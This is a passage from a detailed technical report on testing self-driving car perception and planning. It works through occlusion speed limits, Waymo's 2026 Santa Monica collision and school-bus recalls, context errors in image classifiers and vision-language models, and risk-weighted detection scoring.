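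Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic damage does not fully replicate real damage. The differences matter most over time and distance. A broken radar stays broken, but the dataset switches off a new random unit in every frame, so a tracker could fill each gap from the frame before. Removing half the lidar points at random leaves every object with about half its points, whereas fog removes far more from distant objects than from near ones. The missing wedge is closer to what mud does, because everything inside it disappears.

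A physical test can avoid these problems by keeping the obstruction fixed. The tester sticks opaque film over a measured share of the lens cover, first at the edge and then in the direction from which the dummy will come, and records the distance of stable detection each time. The tester then repeats the test with wet mud, water droplets and ice, taking a photograph through the lens before each run to show how much they block. If the car has washers or heaters, the result should include the time until the view is clear again. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres during five seconds of washing and wiping, which is more than the stopping distance on a wet road. "Noticing poor sight and falling back safely" covers whether the car detects that its view is blocked.

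### The speed for a road one cannot see

No detector can report a pedestrian whose light, echo or heat never reaches a sensor, just as no software could have found the Nashville gun that never came into a camera's view. What the car can control is its speed. The stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), must not exceed the clear distance s, which is how far ahead of the car someone could first come into view. Setting the two equal gives

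v² + 2atv − 2as = 0, so v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at.

Suppose an automated car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), it travels 2.3 metres before it begins to brake and 4.1 metres while braking, a total of about 6.4 metres. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), it travels 3.4 metres before braking and 8.9 metres while braking, a total of about 12.3 metres. The stopping distance nearly doubles even though the speed rises by less than half. The table gives the highest speed from which this car can stop within various clear distances. The wet-road figures are based on braking at 4 m/s².

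| Clear distance | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 10.5 mph | 8.6 mph |
| 5 m | 14.6 mph | 11.7 mph |
| 10 m | 22.2 mph | 17.5 mph |
| 20 m | 33.0 mph | 25.7 mph |

Faster software helps only a little. With a clear distance of five metres on a dry road, a car that reacted instantly could drive at 18.7 mph instead of 14.6.

The clear distance follows from geometry. Suppose a camera on the front bumper passes c metres to the side of a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian stands g metres past the end of a van and p metres in from the row's edge. The van stops blocking the camera's view of the pedestrian cg/p metres before the camera reaches the van's corner. With c = 1.5, g = 1 and p = 0.5, this happens three metres before the corner, when the pedestrian is four metres ahead, and the car should be doing no more than 12.7 mph. Driving a metre farther from the row lengthens the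 clear distance to six metres and raises the limit to 16.3 mph. With c = 1.5, a camera behind the windscreen, two metres farther back, would first see the pedestrian only two metres in front of the bumper. A message from another vehicle with a better view could also alert the car sooner.

### Assuming that someone is there

A planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes one that accounts for road users hidden from the car's sensors. It keeps a set of the positions and speeds that a hidden road user could have. At each step, it updates the set to include every position and speed that could follow under the rules of motion, then removes those that would now be in view, since the sensors detect nobody there. For example, if the mouth of a side street has been in view for three seconds and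 nothing has come out, the planner can rule out a fast car just behind the corner.

The planner then prepares for two outcomes. In the optimistic one, visible road users do what the software predicts and nobody emerges, so the car can carry on. For the other, it accounts for everything hidden road users could do and requires that the car can still avoid a collision. The car doesn't have to stop at every corner as long as it still has a safe response, and it can plan to speed up once it has a better view.

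Critics usually say that such planners drive too timidly. If every parked van may hide a running child and the clear distance is four metres, the car can't exceed 12.7 mph anywhere along the row. A 500-metre street then takes 88 seconds instead of 45 at 25 mph, and the drivers behind are delayed too. Nyberg and colleagues treat this as a key challenge. They also object to the common design in which an ordinary planner proposes a path and a separate safety check steps in when the path is dangerous, because the late corrections can be uncomfortable. Their planner accounts for possible interventions from the start. They tested it in a simulated scenario, so we can't tell from their results how it would perform on a real street full of parked vans.

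How cautiously the planner drives depends mostly on what it assumes about the people it can't see. Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee covers hidden road users who follow the rules, and it assumes that the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight. If the rules keep pedestrians on the pavement between crossings, the car can pass the vans at 25 mph and the guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover a child who runs out. A planner that gives each hidden pedestrian a probability can avoid both ignoring that child and driving too timidly. According to the same paper, however, the usual methods for doing this sample possible futures and handle rare events poorly. A buyer should ask which hidden road users the planner assumes, how fast they may move and where they may cross.

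Nyberg and colleagues list three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which a Waymo car hit a road user who had been hidden behind a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV. The reported injuries were minor.

A test for hidden pedestrians has to score the car's speed before anyone appears. The tester parks a van at the roadside, releases a dummy from behind it in a random half of the runs, and in every run records the car's speed when the dummy would first come into view. The car fails the run if that speed is above the speed given by the formula, whether or not the dummy came out. In the runs without a dummy, the tester also measures the time lost to caution and any needless hard braking.

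### The Santa Monica collision

On the clear, dry morning of January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with no one on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the car and a school camera. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She reported minor injuries.

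NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the federal investigation, reports that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV instead. The difference matters for judging the car, because a queue outside a school at drop-off time is itself a sign that children may be getting out. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) adds the police's preliminary finding that she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, so a planner that allowed only for pedestrians who use crosswalks would not have accounted for her.

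According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with each metre travelled. Between 17 and 6 mph, it fell by 289 − 36 = 253. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about another half metre to stop. At 15 mph the square is 225, so a car that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached her. This comparison assumes that she would have come into view at the same distance, and it relies on Waymo's own speeds because the NTSB gives no impact speed.

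The figure of 15 mph reflects a nearby speed limit. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The car's speed was legal where it hit her, but the Suburban blocked the view as much there as it would have in the 15-mph zone.

In its defence, Waymo says a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. Waymo didn't name the model, but it may well have been NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, described in 2022 in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. In simulations of 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes, the Waymo system avoided 12 collisions and the modelled human avoided 10. The comparison is demanding in one respect,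 because the modelled driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

The comparison with NIEON is lenient in another respect, because NIEON has the same speed and position as the Waymo car until the moment of conflict and differs only in how it brakes and steers from then on. Scanlon and colleagues count "managing occlusions" and keeping to the speed limit as ways of avoiding a conflict, but the comparison leaves both out. If Waymo used this model, its hypothetical human also drove past the queue at 17 mph, and the comparison did not include a parent who knew the school and passed at 12 mph.

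The modelled impact speed of 14 mph is also sensitive to the reaction time the model assigns. With NIEON's braking values, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only about 0.3 seconds. If the modelled driver had begun braking a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been between 11 and 12 mph, and if two tenths earlier, about 8 mph. Waymo's figures are decent evidence that its car braked early and hard, but not that 17 mph was a sensible speed beside that queue.

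In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer model called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* reports that ReD simulates how a careful driver handles uncertainty about what other road users intend. Rerunning the Santa Monica crash with ReD would be useful, provided the modelled driver chose its own speed when approaching the queue.

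The federal regulator, NHTSA, is looking at the approach speed as part of an investigation it opened on January 28, 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, with children about. It will also examine whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits near schools and how they behave after an impact. Waymo has since replied to detailed questions, including how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. On November 9, when NHTSA opened a further query over school buses, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the January investigation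 but gave no outcome.

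## Testing whether the system reads the situation correctly

A robotaxi's detector can draw a correct box around every car in a queue outside a school, yet the robotaxi may still drive past too fast for a street where children may step out. An object's context is the surroundings that give it meaning, and a system can fail by ignoring context or by relying on it too heavily. Standard detection tests rarely reveal either failure because they score only the boxes and mostly use ordinary settings.

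### Context as a help and as a trap

Suppose a person is three times as likely as a post to produce a particular blurred upright shape in an image. On a pedestrian crossing with about as many people as posts, the odds that the shape is a person are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If identical pixels appear on a motorway shoulder with one person for every 99 posts, the odds are 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Both results come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds based on the setting alone by the strength of the evidence in the image.

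Using the setting in this way reduces the total number of errors, but the remaining errors affect people in unusual places, such as a driver standing beside her broken-down car. A clear picture can outweigh the setting. If the shape were 1,000 times as likely to come from a person as from something else, the probability that it was a person on the shoulder would be 91%. Context therefore does most harm when the image is poor, so a test with people in unlikely places should include dusk, fog and long distances.

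A neural network learns these odds implicitly from labels, but a label such as "cow" doesn't show which features make the animal a cow. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, relying on the grass lowers the training error, so the network learns to do so.

### Animals, elephants and swapped backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona measured how new places affect an animal classifier's accuracy, using pictures from twenty fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained the classifier on pictures from some of the cameras, then tested it on new pictures from the same cameras and on pictures from others. It misclassified about 19% of the animals at the familiar places and 41% at the unfamiliar ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%.

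Even with cropping, which removes most of the background, the error rate more than doubled at the new locations, so the background was probably not the only cause. A new camera also records animals from a different angle, at a different distance and in different light. Whatever the cause, the result is a strong reason to keep test locations out of the training data.

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and moved it step by step across the picture. When they moved an elephant through a living room, detectors sometimes missed it or mislabelled it. The detectors also changed the labels of other objects in the room or stopped detecting them, although those objects' pixels had not changed. This can happen because a detector uses a wide area of the image around each object.

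Pasted objects have unnatural edges and lighting, so the experiment can't show how often such errors occur in real scenes. It does show that a tester who adds an object should score the detector on everything in the picture, and should fail a detector that finds an added dummy but no longer finds the cyclist beside it.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues separated objects from their backgrounds in photographs of nine broad classes, including dogs, birds and vehicles. Networks that received only the background did clearly better than chance. When the researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object, they could cause wrong answers for up to 87.5% of the objects that the network could otherwise classify. That is a worst case, because the background behind a pedestrian on a real road is not chosen to cause errors. More accurate networks tended to depend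 less on the background.

Better training has not removed the problem, however. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, a family of networks trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. Many models that answer questions about pictures use such a network to process the image. One CLIP network recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% on grass. The researchers had picked pairs of backgrounds on which CLIP did badly, so the typical drop is smaller.

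The same backgrounds had little effect on networks trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs. Each training set seems to create its own misleading associations, so a background test that one network fails may miss the weaknesses of another. Suppliers who replace the network in their product should therefore repeat the old test and also look for backgrounds that mislead the new network. The study used still pictures of animals and did not measure how often a robotaxi on the road in 2026 makes such errors.

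### Answers that don't depend on the picture

Vision-language models can also fail by giving a sensible answer about a street scene without using the picture. A model asked what a car should do at a crossing with a pedestrian can correctly answer "slow down and give way" from the wording alone, so the answer is not evidence that the model detected the pedestrian.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests whether models read driving scenes correctly. They put 20,498 questions to 12 models in 17 settings: one with clean images, 15 with images damaged in different ways, and one with no image. The questions covered what was in the scene, what would happen next and what the car should do. When the image was damaged or missing, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or clues in the question. Some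 scores hardly changed without the image.

The researchers partly blamed the test data and the scoring methods. If 80% of the correct answers in a test are "going straight", a model that always gives that answer scores 80% with its cameras switched off. A tester can correct for this by calculating how much of the remaining room for improvement the picture fills:

gain from the image = (score with image − score without) / (100 − score without).

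A model that scores 84% with the image and 80% without it gains 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. A second model that scores 70% with the image and 30% without it gains 40 of a possible 70, or 57%. The second model has the lower score with the image but makes far more use of it. The gain doesn't show which model is safer, since both still give many wrong answers.

Using general knowledge is acceptable in itself. A human driver in fog also relies on knowing where crossings usually are. It becomes a problem when the model outputs a guess as if it were an observation, because the software or person receiving the answer can't tell the two apart. For a picture that doesn't contain the answer, the test should count "cannot tell" as correct.

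Later work has not solved the problem. The winner of the RoboSense contest, described earlier, still misread many driving scenes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examined driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Planning scores fell sharply when the researchers withheld information about the car's own motion and route, but changed little when they removed the written reasoning. A convincing explanation of a manoeuvre is therefore weak evidence of why the model chose it.

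### Paired scenes

The most useful test of context compares two scenes that differ in one detail. Some changes, such as a school bus folding in its stop arm, should alter the car's behaviour, while others, such as a different colour of car behind the bus, should not. The tester needs both kinds because a system that ignores the stop arm passes every pair in which behaviour should stay the same, and a system that reacts to every change passes many of the pairs in which behaviour should differ.

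Each row of the table makes a single change to the same scene. A school bus has stopped on an undivided street in daylight, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and the test car approaches from the opposite direction. The car should stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is in.

| Change to the scene | Correct behaviour | Likely fault if the car gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
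| Lights off, arm in, nobody nearby | Pass slowly | Treats every school bus as loading |
| City bus with hazard lights instead | Pass with care | Treats any flashing bus as a school bus |
| Raised median between car and bus | Continue with care, in Texas and many other states | Ignores the road layout |
| Lights go off and arm folds in after a minute | Move off when clear | Does not register the end of the stop |
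| Other cars drive past the bus | Stay | Follows the traffic |
| A second bus pulls up behind the car | Stay | Gives priority to clearing the way |
| Car approaches from a side street | Stop and stay | Recognises the signals from one side only |
| Rain at dusk | Stop and stay | Loses the lights or the arm in poor light |

The car passes a pair only if it behaves correctly in both scenes. A car that stops for every bus and never moves off would pass the original scene and the last four rows, but fail the first four. A system that guesses at random between stopping and going will get half the scenes right but only a quarter of the pairs.

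Each run has to continue until the bus has finished loading. Otherwise, a car that stops but drives on five seconds later would pass the test. The tester should also record the steps in between, such as whether the software recognised the bus and registered the signals, what it predicted the bus would do and what path it planned. For a vision-language model, the tester can ask about each step separately, then repeat the questions without the image.

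On a closed track, the bus driver can fold the arm in while everything else stays the same. Editing recorded video is cheaper, but it can leave traces around the missing arm. A tester who uses edited video should therefore include a few scenes edited in ways that don't change their meaning. If the system's answer changes for those scenes too, the system is probably reacting to the editing.

Next, the tester moves the same object to other settings. A stop arm could appear on a hill, in front of a red building or beside a row of parked buses. For a school gun detector, the same replica pistol could appear in an officer's holster, in a student's hand and on a stage during a play. The detector may be right to flag the pistol in all three settings, but the appropriate response isn't the same in each.

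The law specifies what a driver must do at a stopped school bus, so testers don't need to vote on the right answer. Other scenes are ambiguous. A man looking at his phone at the kerb might be about to cross or waiting for a taxi. For scenes like this, several people should judge each clip without seeing the system's answer or each other's, and the tester should report how much they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is common. Suppose two judges each answer "slow down" for 80% of the clips and agree on 90% of all clips. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of clips (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

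When five judges split three to two on a clip, treating the majority answer as the truth hides that careful people disagree. It is better to keep such clips in a separate group and check whether the system does something that is safe under either reading, such as slowing down early.

### How Waymo's cars came to drive past school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to stop for school buses and then drive on while children could still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation, which the company had to submit to the regulator. The cars already had features meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

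The new predictions could indicate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way, although the red lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. Waymo says the older features had not caused this behaviour before the release. A test of bus detection would not have revealed the error, since the cars had slowed or stopped for the buses. They moved because the system misjudged whether the bus needed them to, and because a rule ranked clearing the way above staying put.

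NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on September 22 that led to the federal investigation. A Waymo car came from a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. It passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front of a bus, and then the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened its investigation on October 17. It thought similar incidents were likely to have happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

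Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while looking into a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On October 30 the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it updated the cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on December 10, when every car already had the new software. NHTSA lists no collisions and 12 citations that Waymo had linked to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14.

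At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. General road testing before a release would probably have missed a fault this rare. A test with a real bus would have had a much better chance of finding it, if the test ran until the bus moved off and included something that made the car appear to be in the way. A change to the prediction software set off the fault, so the whole set of paired scenes has to be run again after changes to any part of the system, including parts unrelated to buses.

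The correction changed the ranking so that a car should no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but does not claim to have corrected the predictions. The system may therefore still wrongly identify a car as blocking a bus, but that error should no longer make the car move.

Early signs suggested that the correction would not be enough. Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin alone by December 1, according to school district figures in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo linked only 12 of them to the fault. At least eight therefore either had another cause or were missing from its analysis, and fixing one cause can't be expected to prevent errors with another. By mid-January the district's count had reached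 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

### The remote worker's answer

In the Austin incident of January 12, 2026, introduced in the first section, a remote assistance agent wrongly answered "No" to a stopped Waymo's query about whether a school bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction on a street without a median at about 7:55 a.m., in clear, dry conditions, and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

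The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied after a fourth vehicle had passed the bus. The Waymo then passed it too, followed by the vehicle behind. The investigators have not yet explained why the agent gave that answer. The four passes could have suggested to anyone watching that the signals were off, but it is not known whether they influenced the agent or how clearly the video showed the lights.

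Whatever the reason, the car had stopped correctly, and asking for help made the outcome worse. A test of such a system must therefore include the people who answer its questions. The tester can send agents recorded scenes of active and inactive buses, with the same picture quality and time pressure as in real work. The most important figure is how often agents who are shown an active bus give the answer that sends the car forward.

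Because a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would only have delayed the car, a company could ask for a second opinion only when the first answer would let the car move. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. The company could also program the system not to act on a "no" while its own software still gives a high probability to active signals.

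A month before the incident, Waymo received NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which requested the criteria by which the car or a remote agent decides that the car may proceed past a stopped school bus. It also requested video showing the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, which are the records needed to tell a wrong prediction from a wrong human answer.

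### Waymo's reply and the recall query

Austin's school district asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined. It said its updates had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

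The comparison with human drivers deserves some weight. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were not Waymo's, and no collision is known to have resulted from the fault behind the recall. But the figure for pedestrian injuries covers all driving, so it is weak evidence about a rare situation in which children walk into the road because they expect traffic to stop. To support the claim about school buses, Waymo would need to publish the share of encounters in which its cars passed illegally, along with the same figure for human drivers on the same routes.

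Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding. The regulator's November recall query, an investigation of the recall, covers 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the date of the remedy (quoted in Chen).

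The counts school officials published don't add up to such a majority. Austin had documented 19 incidents by late November 2025 and five more by mid-January. Atlanta's schools had reported six by early December. The regulator must have other reports or count differently, so the published figures can't show how well the correction worked.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* adds that the company would answer the regulator's questions. Waymo also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for self-driving software that changes over time.

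### What a period without citations can show

There were about 20 weeks of school between late March and early November. In the previous winter, Austin had recorded five incidents in about eight weeks, including holidays. Even a slower rate of one citation every two weeks would have produced about ten in those 20 weeks. If citations occur independently, the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 20,000. Unless Austin's enforcement weakened or Waymo's cars met far fewer buses, something has improved.

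The extent is harder to measure because not every illegal pass leads to a citation. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault occurred on September 22, 2025. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing vehicles. Without such cameras, a citation may depend on a police officer or another witness being there.

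Suppose the cars meet n stopped buses and pass a share p of them illegally, and a share c of those passes leads to a citation. The chance of a citation at each encounter is then pc. By the rule of three, n encounters without one put the 95% upper bound on pc at 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(nc).

Over 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses, the upper bound on the rate of illegal passes is 0.1% if every illegal pass leads to a citation. If only one in five does, the upper bound is 0.5%, which would allow 15 illegal passes. Waymo's statement gave neither the number of encounters nor the share of illegal passes that lead to citations. In a December 2025 letter, the regulator asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The company can also avoid relying on citations, because its cars record their surroundings and it can count illegal passes itself.

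The quiet period also does not show that the recall worked. Waymo finished installing the correction in November 2025, but its cars were still illegally passing buses in January and March. If the improvement began after March, a later software change or a new procedure for remote agents is a more likely cause. A count of illegal passes per thousand encounters, separated by software version and city, could distinguish these explanations.

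### Closed lanes on the freeway

A second recall in 2026 involved a similar conflict between rules. On April 11 and 19, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again based on Waymo's own account, covers 3,871 vehicles.

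Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. That wording doesn't show how many of the Bay Area cars failed in each way. The repair depends on the cause, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane needs better perception, while one that recognises the closure but crosses the cones to avoid something else needs a different ranking of dangers.

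The new software addresses both causes and slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is sensible because it helps even when the detection is uncertain. Testers could check the software with a row of cones that closes a lane, the same cones stacked on the shoulder, and a closed lane beside an open one with debris in it. The third scene would show whether the car still enters a closed lane to avoid a hazard.

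Waymo limited freeway driving after the Phoenix events and again after those in the Bay Area, and began to resume it on June 25. In Austin, by contrast, it had kept driving during school bus hours despite the district's request. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic rules. A company could set these criteria before release. For example, it could withdraw its cars from school routes after a second confirmed illegal pass, and return them only when the paired tests have found the cause and shown that the repair works.

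## Scoring errors by the harm they can do

A count of school buses passed illegally measures behavior that can hurt people. Most published comparisons of detectors instead use average precision. This score gives every object of a class the same weight regardless of location, so it can rank the more dangerous of two detectors higher.

To calculate average precision, the tester sorts a detector's reports from most to least confident and goes through them in order. Each correct report raises recall by one step, and the tester multiplies that step by the precision so far. Average precision is the sum of these products, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It ranges from 0 to 1.

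Suppose a child is standing in the lane 10 metres ahead of a car, and four cars are parked 80 metres away. Detector A finds all four parked cars but misses the child. Detector B finds the child and two of the cars, and also reports a car in an empty field.

| Place in list | Detector A | Precision so far | Detector B | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parked car | 1/1 | Child | 1/1 |
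| 2 | Parked car | 2/2 | Parked car | 2/2 |
| 3 | Parked car | 3/3 | False alarm | 2/3 |
| 4 | Parked car | 4/4 | Parked car | 3/4 |

With five objects, each correct report is worth a step of 0.2. Detector A scores 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.80, and detector B scores 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.55. Detector A scores much higher even though it would let the car hit the child.

Benchmarks usually calculate average precision for each class and then take the mean, so an object counts for less when its class is more common. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on night pictures that contained 2,000 cars and 22 trucks. Both classes count equally in the mean, so missing one truck lowers it roughly 90 times as much as missing one car. Within the pedestrian class, a child in the lane counts the same as an adult on a distant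 pavement.

### Weighting objects by danger

The simplest correction gives nearby objects more weight. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives an object at distance d from the car a weight of 1 − (d/D)², which falls from 1 at the car to 0 at a maximum distance D. If D is 100 metres, the child has a weight of 0.99 and each parked car has a weight of 0.36. The objects detector A finds then make up 59% of the total weight, and those detector B finds make up 70%, which reverses the ranking.

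When D is 200 metres, however, each parked car has a weight of 0.84, and detector A leads again, by 77% to 61%. The tester should set D before the test, preferably from the stopping distance, because a supplier who could choose D afterwards could determine which detector wins.

Weighting by distance alone also treats a car 10 metres behind the same as one 10 metres ahead. The 2022 paper therefore adds a weight for how close to the car a collision could occur and another for how soon. A related measure, time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed. At 30 km/h, the car in the example reaches the child in 1.2 seconds. This measure assumes constant speeds, so if a car follows another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite even at the moment the leading driver brakes hard.

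*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for each level of collision risk, beginning with objects that pose an imminent risk. Detector A misses the only object at that level, so its recall there is zero, however many parked cars it detects. Two other scores consider factors besides distance and time. *EPSM* (2025) includes how severe a collision would be if the system missed the object, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes how late the system detects it.

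Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express a miss as the braking it would demand. For a stationary object at distance R, their calculation is the stopping-distance formula solved for the deceleration:

a = v²/(2(R − vt)).

They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 km/h must then brake at 4.6 m/s² to stop for the child, which they class as critical, but at only 0.45 m/s² for a stationary car 80 metres ahead in its lane, which they class as safe. The full version also allows for an object that is itself braking. This matters in practice because 42% of the missed objects that required braking above 3 m/s² never had a time to collision below two seconds.

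Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to three detection systems on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their critical thresholds. Not all the remaining errors were near-crashes. Because the calculation ignores lanes, about 90% of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes involved cars outside the test vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find recordings that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

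### Comparing the plans

A tester can score an error by how much it would change the car's driving, instead of choosing weights. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural network planner on recorded drives to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around the car. They ran the planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run produced a probability for every position the car might occupy over the next few seconds.

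The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities, Q, departs from another, P. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all positions and is zero if the detections are perfect.

Suppose the planner can only stop or keep going, and it gives stopping a 90% probability when it receives the child's position but only 5% when the detector has missed her. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If missing a parked car only lowers the probability of stopping from 5% to 4%, the divergence is about 0.001. Missing the child therefore gets a much higher score, even though nobody decided in advance that she mattered more.

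Philion and colleagues also generated scenes in which their planner-based score and the standard scores disagreed about which detections were worse. People sided with the planner-based score 79% of the time. This supports planner-based scoring, but it measures agreement with people's intuitions and not with crashes.

The score depends on the planner. If the planner predicts that bicycles will follow their lane, as Uber's software did in Tempe, a detector would lose few points for missing the woman pushing a bicycle across the road. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which develops a later score of this kind, warns that testers should compare results only from the same planner, and should check the planner first.

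The 2020 planner also uses a map that ends 60 metres ahead of the car. Failing to detect a stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead therefore doesn't affect the score, even though a car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 80 metres to stop on a dry road. A large difference between plans also isn't necessarily dangerous. If a car can pass an obstacle safely on either side, an error that moves the plan from left to right still raises the score.

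### Driving the whole system in simulation

When a detector is tested on a recording, its output can't change how the car drives. In a simulator, the detector's errors can affect tracking, planning and braking, so the tester can count collisions. The tester can also see when the car recovers from an error, for example by braking harder after missing a pedestrian for half a second.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran simulated driving tests with 16 lidar detectors on 36 routes in CARLA and compared the outcomes with each detector's scores. Average precision did better than its critics might expect, with a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Weighting it by distance raised this correlation to 0.96 but lowered the correlation with an overall driving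 score that also rewards finishing the route. The average distance between plans made from true objects and plans made from detected objects had a correlation of only 0.77 with collisions.

The 16 detectors came from eight designs, each tested after half of its training and again after all of it. A half-trained detector is probably worse at finding both near and far objects, so almost any sensible score will rank it lower. The study is therefore less useful for choosing between two good detectors that miss different things, which is the choice a buyer faces. It also used only one planner and did not test the divergence score of Philion and colleagues.

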